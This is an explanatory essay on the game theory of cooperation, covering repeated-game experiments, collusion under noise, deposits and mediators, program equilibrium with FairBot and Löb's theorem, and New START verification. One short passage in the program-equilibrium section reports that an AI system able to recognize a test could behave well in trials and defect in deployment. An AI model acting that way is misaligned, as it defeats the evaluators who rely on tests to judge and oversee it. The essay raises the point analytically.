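Character seems to matter less. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that altruism, patience or attitudes to risk affected cooperation in games where cooperating was an equilibrium. When one team of experimenters asked players for their motives, most said they mainly wanted to earn the most points in the long run.

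### Testing whether doubt is the cause

A low *p\** generally goes with a high return to cooperation, so the pattern might have little to do with doubt about the other player. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues checked this in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* by changing the number of players. If four governments had the payoffs of the spy swap, δ = 0.8 and an arrangement that collapsed if any of them defected, each would still need a probability of at least 1/4 that all the others would cooperate. A government that judged the other three independently would have to be about 63% sure of each one, since 0.63³ is 0.25.

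Larger groups did cooperate less in the experiment. The researchers could also offset an increase in group size by making defection less tempting, roughly as this calculation predicts.

They then let players chat before a game in which the rate of ongoing cooperation had been below 1%, and the rate rose to 80%. The players' promises weren't binding and the payoffs were the same as before, so the talk seems to have worked by reducing doubt. When the researchers lowered δ until cooperation was barely an equilibrium, chatting made no difference.

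Strategic uncertainty also helps explain behavior in games with a known last round, where backward induction implies that players should defect from the start. Over *H* rounds against a grim trigger player, a player who always cooperates earns *H*, while one who defects at once earns 1 + *g*. The formula becomes *p\** = *ℓ*/(*ℓ* + *H* − 1 − *g*). For the spy swap, this gives 1/3 with four rounds and 1/9 with ten.

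Embrey and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed five earlier experiments and ran a new one with games of four or eight rounds. They chose the payoffs so that *p\** was about 0.4 both in an eight-round game with a strong temptation to defect and in a four-round game with a weaker one. In each of these games, 40% to 60% of subjects cooperated in the first round, with no significant difference between the two games. The eight-round game should have produced more cooperation if people cooperate in long games because they can't reason back through so many rounds.

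Backward induction did eventually affect how these games ended, but people take far longer to exploit a known end date than the theory implies. With practice, subjects learned to cooperate until some chosen round, provided the other player did too, and then defect. The best reply to someone who will defect from round five is to defect from round four, so the first defection slowly moved earlier. In an eight-round game with the weaker temptation to defect, nearly 90% of subjects were still cooperating in the first round after thirty games. Simulations of how the subjects learned suggested that cooperation would keep declining but could last a long time.

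Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed strategic uncertainty by telling subjects that they were playing against a computer that used grim trigger, and explaining what it would do. With the payoffs they used, the best plan was to cooperate throughout if δ was above 1/2 and to defect throughout if it was below. As δ rose from 0.1 to 0.7, the share of students who cooperated in the first round rose from 10% to 76%. Duffy and colleagues estimate from the pooled data that the share would rise only from 46% to 56% among inexperienced people playing each other.

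Even so, only 1% to 3% of subjects in the three samples made the best choice every time. In one group of students, 52% cooperated at least once after they had defected, even though the computer was then certain to defect for the rest of the game. Others seem to have tried to guess the last round and defect in it, although the chance of another round never changed. If people make such errors against a fully predictable opponent, some of their strange moves against each other are probably errors too, and a player who treats every such move as hostile will often be wrong.

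### When a mistake looks like a betrayal

When two governments play tit for tat, a single accidental defection makes them take turns retaliating. Each government then gets 3 and 0 in alternate years, which averages 1.5 instead of 2.

Only another mistake can end this alternating retaliation. If the government whose turn it is to retaliate releases its captive by accident, cooperation resumes. If the one whose turn it is to release fails to do so, both defect every year until the next mistake. When the two kinds of accident are equally likely, the governments spend a quarter of the time cooperating, half of it taking turns to retaliate and a quarter in joint defection. Their long-run average is therefore ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 + ¼ × 1 = 1.5, the same as if each had decided by tossing a coin. Making mistakes rarer doesn't change this average, because it lengthens the bad spells as much as the good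 ones.

A government can break the cycle by sometimes forgiving a defection, a strategy known as generous tit for tat. Suppose two governments each cooperate every time the other has cooperated, and one time in three when the other has defected. If 1% of moves come out as the opposite of what the government intended, the two average 1.97.

Too much generosity encourages exploitation. If North forgives with probability *q*, South can gain 1 by keeping its captive this year, but its chance of getting its own spy back next year falls from 1 to *q*. The spy is worth 2 to South, so its expected loss is 2δ(1 − *q*). At δ = 0.8, and ignoring accidents, this loss deters South only if *q* is at most 3/8.

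In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied how people deal with such accidents. They recruited 384 subjects for games with δ = 7/8, and in the main conditions a computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's final move, not the intended one. Two grim trigger players would have done badly, because the computer reversed at least one of a pair's moves in about one round out of four.

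A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner received 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the condition. When the partner received 3 points, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and subjects cooperated 32% of the time, compared with 49% to 61% in the other three conditions. Most of the increase came between 3 and 4 points. A calculation like the one for *p\** would have predicted a large increase between 4 and 5, so this index seems to predict cooperation less well when moves can go wrong.

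Subjects adapted to the accidents mainly by being slow to punish. In the three conditions with cooperative equilibria, they kept cooperating 63% to 77% of the time after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without accidents. Many waited for two or three defections in a row before defecting themselves. Tit for tat was uncommon. Subjects were also somewhat more forgiving, returning to cooperation in 18% to 33% of the rounds just after it had broken down, compared with 6% to 28% without accidents.

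Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones wherever cooperation was an equilibrium. Still, a substantial number of subjects always defected, which would have been their best choice if most others had done the same. A few described a plan to cooperate at first and then defect, hoping their partner would blame the computer. Leniency allows some cheating of this kind, but in this experiment its benefits outweighed the losses from cheating. The result also seems solid, since FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that another team successfully repeated the study in 2016.

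### Punishing the innocent

Sometimes neither side can see the other's moves, only a result that also depends on luck. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analyzed a group of firms that have agreed to limit their output to keep the price high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not how much the others produce. The price falls if another firm secretly produces more, but it also falls if demand is weak, and no firm can observe demand directly.

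In the model, the firms settle on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, they keep to the agreement. When the price drops below it, they all produce more for a fixed number of rounds, as they would without an agreement, and then resume cooperating. A firm that cheats makes more money in the current round but also makes a price war more likely.

Let *a* be the chance of a false alarm in a round when nobody has cheated, and *k* the number of rounds that a price war lasts. If R is a firm's profit per round under the agreement and P its profit in a price war, the value of the arrangement to the firm is

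V = P/(1 − δ) + (R − P)/(1 − δ + *a*δ(1 − δᵏ)).

The first term is what the firm would earn without an agreement. The second is what it gains from the agreement, and that gain shrinks as false alarms become more frequent or price wars last longer.

For example, take two sellers with the payoffs of the spy swap and δ = 0.9. Suppose the price collapses in 10% of rounds if both keep to the agreement and in 60% if one of them cheats. A seller who cheats gains 1 immediately. With three-round price wars, the added risk of a war reduces the cheat's later payoffs by 0.98 on average, which is slightly too little to deter cheating. With four-round wars, the reduction is 1.18 and the agreement holds. Each seller then averages 1.76 a round after discounting, compared with 2 if they could see each other's conduct perfectly. If the first false alarm ended cooperation forever, they would average 1.53.

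No firm in this equilibrium ever cheats, and all the firms know it. When the price falls, they know that weak demand is the cause, but they start the price war anyway. If they let low prices go unpunished, each firm could profit by producing more, and firms would soon start cheating. Firms can reduce the waste from price wars by agreeing to a smaller cut in output. They then have less to gain by cheating, so the price wars can be rarer or shorter.

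Green and Porter also showed that price wars can be part of successful collusion, so an outsider should not assume from repeated price wars that collusion is failing. Many people had made that assumption and had concluded that no authority needed to step in.

Groups can also use collective punishment because they can't identify the offender. If strangers meet at random and anonymously, a victim cannot retaliate against the person who cheated. In theory, the group can still deter cheating if each player who suffers a defection defects on all later partners, so that defection spreads until it reaches the culprit. Most of the people it harms along the way have done nothing wrong. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment that tested this with groups of 6 and 14, δ = 0.9 and the same *g* and *ℓ* as in the spy swap. Cooperation fell to about the level seen when people meet only once, while fixed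 pairs in the same game cooperated much more. They conclude that cooperation is unlikely to arise among anonymous strangers unless the group is small and the payoffs are favorable.

### When each side sees something different

Green and Porter's firms all see the same price, so they know when a price war starts and ends. The economist George Stigler had described a harder case in 1964, in which sellers post their prices but can give customers secret discounts. Each seller has to judge the others by its own sales, which nobody else sees.

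When a seller who is confident that its rival is cooperating has a bad month, the most likely explanation is bad luck. The rival has probably noticed nothing and expects to go on cooperating, so it would see punishment as an unprovoked attack. The seller therefore does better not to punish. But if both sellers reason this way, neither will ever punish a bad month, and both can cheat safely.

When the two sides' errors are independent, this problem generally rules out cooperative equilibria in which the players follow fixed rules, so they have to randomize. In some equilibria, each player sometimes defects from the start, so a bad signal is real evidence that the other player is defecting. In others, the players choose their probabilities so that each is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and therefore loses nothing by punishing.

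Probably few people work this out, but they can still cooperate with private signals. In one of the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, signals were wrong 10% of the time. In the last few games, 61% of subjects cooperated in the first round when each side saw only its own signal, 73% when both saw both signals, and 65% when they could see the actual moves. The accuracy of the signals can matter more than who sees them. In a second experiment, 78% cooperated in the first round when signals were right 90% of the time, but only 44% did when signals were right 60% of the time. From the pooled data, one would expect about 43% to cooperate even if the players were never going to meet again.

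A third experiment occasionally replaced a player's payoff with the one for cooperating while the other player defects. Subjects cooperated 68% of the time when the experimenters revealed these changes afterward, but only 21% when they kept them secret. With just 16 participants, the exact figures are unreliable, but the direction of the difference is plausible and suggests one benefit of sharing treaty inspection findings with both sides.

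People with private signals were about as slow to punish as people with shared ones. But once they started punishing, those with private signals were less likely to go back to cooperating, perhaps because neither side could tell when the other considered the dispute settled.

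## Can rules make cooperation the best choice in a single encounter?

Suppose North and South are about to break off relations for good, and each still holds one captive. Neither can punish the other later for keeping a captive, so under the existing rules both will keep theirs. But they could change the rules before they decide.

Mechanism design is the part of game theory that studies how to choose such rules. The designer starts from the desired outcome, here a completed swap, and looks for a mechanism, which is a set of rules added to the encounter so that self-interested players will bring that outcome about. Game theorists more often take the rules as given and work out what the players will do.

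A mechanism has to meet two constraints. The first, incentive compatibility, means that each player does best by complying with the rules or, if asked a question, by answering truthfully. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) points out that an auctioneer can't ask bidders what a painting is worth to them and give it for free to whoever names the highest number, because the bidders would have no reason to answer honestly. The second, the participation constraint, means that each player must expect to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. A government can sometimes ignore this constraint when it makes rules for its own citizens, but nobody can force North and South to sign an agreement.

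### Deposits

Suppose each government pays a deposit of *d* to a third party before the swap. A government that releases its captive gets its deposit back, and one that keeps its captive forfeits the deposit to the other side. If both keep their captives, the two payments cancel out.

| | South cooperates | South defects |
|---|---|---|
| **North cooperates** | 2, 2 | *d*, 3 − *d* |
| **North defects** | 3 − *d*, *d* | 1, 1 |

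If South cooperates, North gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *d* by defecting. If South defects, North gets *d* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases when *d* is above 1. With *d* = 1.5, the game becomes:

| | South cooperates | South defects |
|---|---|---|
| **North cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **North defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

North now gains 0.5 by cooperating, whatever South does, so it doesn't have to trust South or guess what South intends. Both release their captives and get their deposits back.

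In general, cooperation is dominant only if the deposit *d* exceeds both the gain from defecting on a cooperator (T − R) and the loss from cooperating with a defector (P − S), which are both 1 in the spy swap. If releasing a captive for nothing reduced a side's payoff by 4 instead of 1, a deposit of 1.5 would only turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and the deposit would have to be above 4 to make cooperation dominant.

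The third party also has to find out who defected. If it catches a defector 90% of the time and wrongly blames a cooperator 10% of the time, defecting raises the expected forfeit by only 0.8*d*, so *d* has to be above 1.25. If it is right only 60% of the time, *d* has to be above 5.

To satisfy the participation constraint, the third party should accept a deposit only if both governments offer one. A government then loses nothing by offering its own. Without this rule, North might pay in 1.5 while South paid nothing. North would then have a reason to release its captive and South would not, so North would end up with 0.

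Choosing who should hold the money is harder. The governments can't hold each other's deposits, because each could keep the other's whatever happened. An outsider who holds both might steal the total of 3. Suppose that after each deal the holder has a 95% chance of another, and that stealing would end its business. It can then expect 19 more deals, so a fee of about 0.16 per deal is enough to keep it honest. The governments can easily afford this, since they gain 2 between them by cooperating. The deposit scheme still depends on repeated dealings, but between the holder and its customers instead of between the two governments.

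In a stag hunt, a guarantor may not need deposits. If it promises 1.5 to any hunter who stays at his post while his partner leaves, waiting becomes the better choice whatever the partner does, so both hunters wait and the guarantor pays nothing. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, describe promised payments of this kind, which steer the players without having to be paid. The same promise wouldn't work in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player also gains by defecting on a cooperator. Madmon and Tennenholtz add that many decentralized systems have no authority that could impose or enforce payments.

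### Would rivals write such rules themselves?

North and South might try to manage without the third party's scheme. Each could promise the other 1.5 for releasing its captive. If a court enforced both promises, the payoffs would be the same as in the second table above. Many economists, following Ronald Coase, expect parties who can bargain freely and make binding contracts to reach an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

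In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) showed that contracts can fail to secure cooperation even when they cost nothing, everyone knows all the payoffs and courts enforce every promise. In their example, two players can each pay 5 to provide one unit of a good that both enjoy. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3.

| | Column contributes | Column doesn't |
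|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Row doesn't** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each promises the other 2 for contributing, joint contribution becomes an equilibrium. But if Column promises Row 2, Row can do better by offering Column slightly more than 1 for every unit that either of them contributes. Column then does better to contribute even if Row doesn't. Row would also have to pay Column for Row's own contribution, which gives Row a reason not to contribute. Row ends up with almost 3 instead of 2. Column can gain in the same way, so promising 2 each is not an equilibrium. In this game, every equilibrium is inefficient and the players randomize over what to promise.

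In the spy swap, the trick gains nothing. North could pay South just over 1 to release its captive while North keeps its own, but North would then get slightly less than the 2 it would get from an honest swap. Jackson and Wilkie's theorem implies that voluntary promises cannot sustain joint cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where T − R is greater than P − S. The two are equal in the spy swap, so promises can work, but they would fail if the temptation to defect were slightly greater.

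The result depends on how the players make their offers. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, both players announce their promises at the same time, and each promise binds only the player who made it. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that making offers in turn allows more of a certain type of efficiency. Jackson and Wilkie concluded that where voluntary promises fail, we should expect other institutions to appear, such as bonding agents, binding adjudication and limits on the contracts people may write.

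A contract that takes effect only if both sides sign it can also make cooperation the best choice, since neither side can then change the terms alone. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats legal contracts as conditional commitments of this kind, and some people would extend such contracts to AI systems. Another example is a seller's promise to match any competitor's price. Such promises can make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller, even though they sound good for customers.

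### A public mediator

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a mechanism that needs no fines or payments. A mediator announces how it will act for anyone who delegates the decision to it. In the spy swap, it could announce that it will cooperate for both governments if both delegate, and defect for a government if the other does not delegate. Each government can still act for itself.

| | South cooperates | South defects | South delegates |
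|---|---|---|---|
| **North cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **North defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **North delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

North never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and it does better if South delegates too. It should therefore delegate even if it thinks South is very unlikely to. Joint defection is still an equilibrium, because a government that delegates alone still gets a payoff of 1, but neither side loses anything by switching to delegation.

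Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in any symmetric game, one where the players' positions are interchangeable, some mediator can achieve the highest total payoff while making it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate to it. According to Ivanov and colleagues, Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in a stricter requirement, that no group of players could gain by leaving the mediator together.

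Governments' willingness to delegate depends on how the mediator treats one that delegates alone. If South defects, releasing North's captive gives the two governments a total of 3, while keeping him gives them 2. A mediator designed only to maximize the total would therefore release him, and no government would delegate to it. Ivanov and colleagues found a related problem when they trained a mediator alongside self-interested computer agents. When they trained it only to maximize the total payoff, agents sometimes did not delegate, so the researchers had to add constraints that made delegating worthwhile for each agent.

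The mediator also needs control over the decision. Otherwise, a government could delegate, wait for the other side's captive to cross the border, and then keep the captive it holds. A neutral state could prevent this by taking custody of both captives and returning them to their captors if either side withdrew. But the neutral state could also sell the captives or favor one side. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* notes that secure computation, a set of methods for calculating a joint result without revealing the inputs, can turn some games with a mediator into games without one. These methods can replace a mediator who only calculates and keeps secrets, but they can't replace one who has to hold prisoners.

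### When only one side knows what a deal is worth

So far, both governments have known all the payoffs. Suppose instead that South holds a captive, North has nobody to exchange for him, and they are negotiating a price. Keeping him is worth either 0 or 8 to South, and getting him back is worth either 2 or 10 to North. Each side knows its own value but thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. The table shows their combined gain from a deal.

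| | Worth 0 to South | Worth 8 to South |
|---|---|---|
| **Worth 2 to North** | 2 | no deal |
| **Worth 10 to North** | 10 | 2 |

An ideal set of rules would produce a deal in three of the four cases, for an average gain of 3.5. The rules would have to get both sides to reveal their values.

If North says the captive is worth 2 to it, it gets him half the time, when he is worth 0 to South. The rules can't charge North more than 2 on average for each such deal, because a North that valued him at 2 would refuse to take part. A North that values him at 10 could therefore say 2 and gain at least 8 half the time, or at least 4 on average. The rules must let it gain at least that much by telling the truth, or it would have a reason to lie. Similarly, a South that values him at 0 could say 8, sell him half the time for at least 8, and gain at least 4 on average.

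Half the time, each side has the value that tempts it to lie, so the rules must leave each with an average gain of at least 2. Together they need at least 4, but there is only 3.5 to share. Unless an outsider adds the missing 0.5, some worthwhile deals must fail, whatever a mediator does. With a fixed price of 8, for example, the average combined gain is 3, because the rivals make no deal when the captive is worth 2 to North and 0 to South.

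The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the general result in 1983. If the two values are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges, no mechanism can satisfy both constraints and produce every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. The problem sometimes disappears when each side has only two possible values. For example, if the captive were worth 0 or 6 to South and 4 or 10 to North, the rules would have to leave the two sides 3 in total, and there would be 4.5 to share. But in general, rivals who would both gain from a deal may fail to reach one even if they trust the courts completely.

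Rules can also fail because they can't account for everything that matters. A deposit can depend on whether a captive crosses the border, but probably not on whether his captors have secretly recruited him first. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) proves that when contracts cannot distinguish all the relevant circumstances, some loss can remain under every available mechanism. The theorem is less informative than it sounds, because the proof relies mostly on the assumption that under any of these mechanisms there are circumstances where no best joint action is an equilibrium. Still, contracts often do leave out important circumstances, and Huang and colleagues argue that it then helps if the players give some weight to each other's welfare.

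### Programs that read each other

The two governments could also let computer programs decide. Each would write a program that receives the text of the other side's program and then chooses whether to release the captive. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proposed a simple program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

If both governments submit this program, both cooperate and get 2. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects and the government that switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing its program. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. The program lets a player commit to cooperating if the other does, in a single encounter and without moving second.

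Tennenholtz extended this to other games and obtained a counterpart of the folk theorem that doesn't require the players to meet again. A program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by each choosing an action or randomizing independently, as long as each gets at least what it could secure alone. These include the unfair split from the repeated game, 2.25 for North and 1.5 for South, which two programs could produce if North's program released its captive with probability 3/4. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

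Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it compares texts instead of behavior. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one side adds even a comment to its code, the other side's program will defect. Giving the program a list of acceptable programs would help only with the ones its author had thought of.

### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that reason about what the other program will do. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof has to follow from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so a statement about what a program will do can be written as a statement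 about numbers.

When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so at first sight they might equally well both cooperate or both defect. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles which they do. It says that if the axioms prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", they also prove X. This is surprising because one would expect the axioms to prove that conditional for every X, even when they cannot prove X.

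Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let Y be the sentence "if there is a proof of Y, then X is true". Suppose there is a proof of Y. A computer could check that proof, so there is also a proof that it exists, and combining the two gives a proof of X. By the theorem's assumption, X is then true. This shows that if there is a proof of Y, then X is true, which is Y itself. The argument is therefore a proof of Y, and X follows.

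For the two FairBots, let A be the statement that North's program cooperates and B the statement that South's program does.

1. The code of the two programs shows that if there is a proof of B, then A is true, and if there is a proof of A, then B is true.
2. Suppose there is a proof of "A and B". Then there is a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. By step 1, A and B are then both true.
4. Peano arithmetic can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves "if there is a proof of 'A and B', then 'A and B' is true".
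5. By Löb's theorem, it also proves "A and B".
6. North's program finds a proof of B, South's finds a proof of A, and both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. The argument does not require the two programs to have the same text, so FairBots written in different programming languages will cooperate. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

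The outcome depends heavily on what the programs try to prove. If each program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, both defect, by the same argument with the two actions exchanged. This happens even though such a program might seem more trusting than FairBot.

FairBot cooperates with a program that would cooperate whatever FairBot did, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this loss by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. This extra proof needs slightly stronger axioms, because FairBot defects against such a program when its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that the search will fail without the added assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional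 cooperators. No program does best against every opponent, because someone could always write an opponent that punishes that particular program.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also run the other program to see what it does. But if each program starts by running the other, neither ever finishes. The program in Oesterheld (2018), *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this by cooperating with a small probability without running the other program. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program's move against it and copies that move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat.

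If the probability of cooperating outright is 5%, two such programs will run each other for about 20 steps on average before one of them cooperates. Every program in the chain then copies that move, so both governments cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates 5% of the time, so the defector gets 1.1 on average, compared with 2 for a program that cooperates. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs of this type respond the same way to any two opponents that act alike, so adding a comment to an opponent's code makes no difference.

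### What a limited search can prove

A practical version of FairBot has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Two FairBots still cooperate if they search through long enough proofs, but the limit creates new problems. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes many such encounters and verifies the results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean.

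Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question about what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and the proof system treats the two words alike, so the programs must take opposite actions. The first program needs proof before it cooperates, so it never cooperates with a defector and must be the one that defects. In the spy swap, it would get 3 and the other program would get 0.

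Other encounters remain unsettled, because proving that a search will fail can take longer than the search itself. Suppose a program defects only if it can prove that its opponent is one particular program, and otherwise cooperates. It will cooperate with a FairBot, but to prove this, the FairBot has to prove that the other program's search for a proof will fail. Whether such a proof fits within the FairBot's limit depends on an unsolved problem in logic. If it doesn't, the FairBot will defect against a program that cooperates with it.

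Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones spread. Constant defection remained an equilibrium, but every simulated population ended in full cooperation. When the programs could learn only part of the truth about each other, cooperation generally increased with the amount they could learn. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* puts language models into games of this kind.

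*Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, post, December 2026) describes a new program that looks for a proof that it should cooperate and a proof that it should defect at the same time, and acts on whichever it finds first. It cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against a program that always defects. If arithmetic contained a contradiction, anything would be provable, so FairBot would cooperate with everyone, while the new program's choice would depend on the order of its search.

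### Is the code shown the code that runs?

All these programs rely on each side seeing the code that will make the other side's decision. Suppose instead that each government can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its rival but takes a different action. If North's program is going to cooperate, South can switch to a defecting program undetected. North's program still cooperates, and South gets 3 instead of 2. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when both sides can always do this, program equilibria without randomization produce only outcomes that are already equilibria of the original game, so in the spy swap both defect.

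For this reason, Barasz and colleagues were cautious about applying their results. They called the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setup, followed by the enormous computations that the proofs might require. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma.

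Testing a program is a partial substitute for reading it, but it works only if the program can't tell the test from the real encounter. If South's program could recognize a trial run, it could cooperate in every trial and defect in the swap. Duclaux and colleagues point out that evaluators of AI systems face the same problem when a system can recognize a test.

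## How have hostile states kept agreements, and why are these rare?

States have no court to hold their deposits, and a government can't show its rival the code that will make its decisions. Even so, the United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons under the New START treaty from 2011 to 2026, although for part of that time Russia was at war with Ukraine, which the United States was arming. The treaty gave each side ways to monitor the other. If one side cheated, the other could respond by building more weapons.

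The treaty gave both sides seven years to get below three limits, which the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) sets out:

- 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each nuclear-armed bomber as one
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and nuclear-armed bombers
- 800 missile launchers and nuclear-armed bombers in total, whether deployed or not

When the seven years ended in February 2018, Russia declared 1,444 deployed warheads and the United States 1,350, according to the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties.

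### How soon a cheat would be caught

The earlier calculation for grim trigger assumed that a government discovers a defection within a year. If it takes *n* years instead, the cheat collects T in each of them before cooperation ends. Honesty is then the better choice if

δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs of the spy swap, the right-hand side is 1/2. At δ = 0.8, a state loses by cheating if the other side finds out within three years (0.8³ is 0.51), but gains if the cheating stays secret for four (0.8⁴ is 0.41). Verification can therefore sustain an agreement by reducing *n*. It can also reduce T, by limiting how much a state can build before its rival notices.

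Each side collected most of its information with its own satellites, and New START forbade interfering with them. This rule goes back to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which, as Krepon points out, also banned deliberate concealment. If a state blinds a satellite under such a rule, its rival can see the violation immediately, even if the rival doesn't yet know what the state is hiding.

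Twice a year, the two sides exchanged data on the numbers, locations and technical features of their weapons. They also had to notify each other as things changed, and the U.S. State Department listed 43 types of notification. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number in a shared database. Each side gave the other 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory, enough time to point a satellite at the gate. These declarations made cheating easier to prove. An inspector who found a missile with an unlisted number, or in an undeclared place, had evidence of a violation without counting the entire arsenal.

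Each side could also make 18 inspections a year at short notice. Ten were at missile, submarine and air bases, and eight at places such as storage sites and test ranges. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads.

Suppose a state has 400 missiles and secretly puts two extra warheads on 40 of them, gaining 80 warheads, or about 5% of the limit. If the other side checks ten missiles a year at random, it has a 65% chance of finding an overloaded one within a year (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and an 88% chance within two. If the state overloads only four missiles, the chance of detection falls to about 10% a year, but the state gains only eight warheads.

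The treaty did not limit spare missiles, so a state could also stockpile them to deploy all at once. But the limit of 800 also covered empty launchers, so a cheating state could not have added many missiles to its force quickly. The treaty also set up a joint commission where the two sides could discuss less clear-cut irregularities before treating them as betrayals.

Both sides used these rights heavily. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in the first year each side carried out all 18 of its permitted inspections and the two exchanged 1,800 notifications. By February 2018, the totals were 252 inspections and more than 14,700 notifications.

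### After the inspections stopped

The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, complaining that its inspectors did not have equal access. It then called off a meeting of the joint commission, and later refused to reschedule it because of US conduct over the war in Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association. In January 2023 the State Department said it could not certify Russia's compliance, objecting more to the lack of access than to Russia's weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the department thought Russia was probably below 1,550 warheads at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess had been too small to matter militarily.

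Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, though Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits. In June the United States stopped sending its own data and notifications and barred Russian inspectors. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the U.S. government called these steps reversible. According to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, the United States also offered talks on a successor treaty without preconditions, which Russia declined that December.

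The American response was closer to tit for tat than to grim trigger, since the United States withheld what Russia was withholding and left open a return to cooperation, though neither side took it. But the limits seem to have outlasted the inspections, at least for a while. Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* quotes the State Department's finding that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits by July 2023, and its warning that American confidence would decline without verification.

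New START allowed only one extension, which the two sides had already used, so it expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had shown no interest in Putin's offer, wanted a better agreement that included China, and was not holding talks with Moscow.

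On November 19, 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and they set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

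A treaty among the United States, Russia and China would be harder to design than New START. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads and the other two have more than 5,000 each. An equal limit near the American level would let China build thousands more, while one near China's level would require the United States and Russia to give up most of their warheads. Trump said that when he asks China to stop building, China asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons.

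### Why a bargain can fail when both sides want it

Wars and arms races waste resources, so rivals should be able to find a bargain that gives each what it could expect to gain by force, without that waste. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why they so often fail to. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would like fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

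Suppose states A and B have 100 a year to divide for five years. They can go to war once. Each loses 10 by fighting, and the winner takes everything from then on. A would win with probability 0.7 in the first year but only 0.3 afterwards, because B is growing stronger.

If A attacks in the first year, it can expect 0.7 × 500 − 10 = 340, and B can expect 0.3 × 500 − 10 = 140. The war wastes 20 of the 500 available, so both would prefer a peaceful split of, say, 350 for A and 150 for B.

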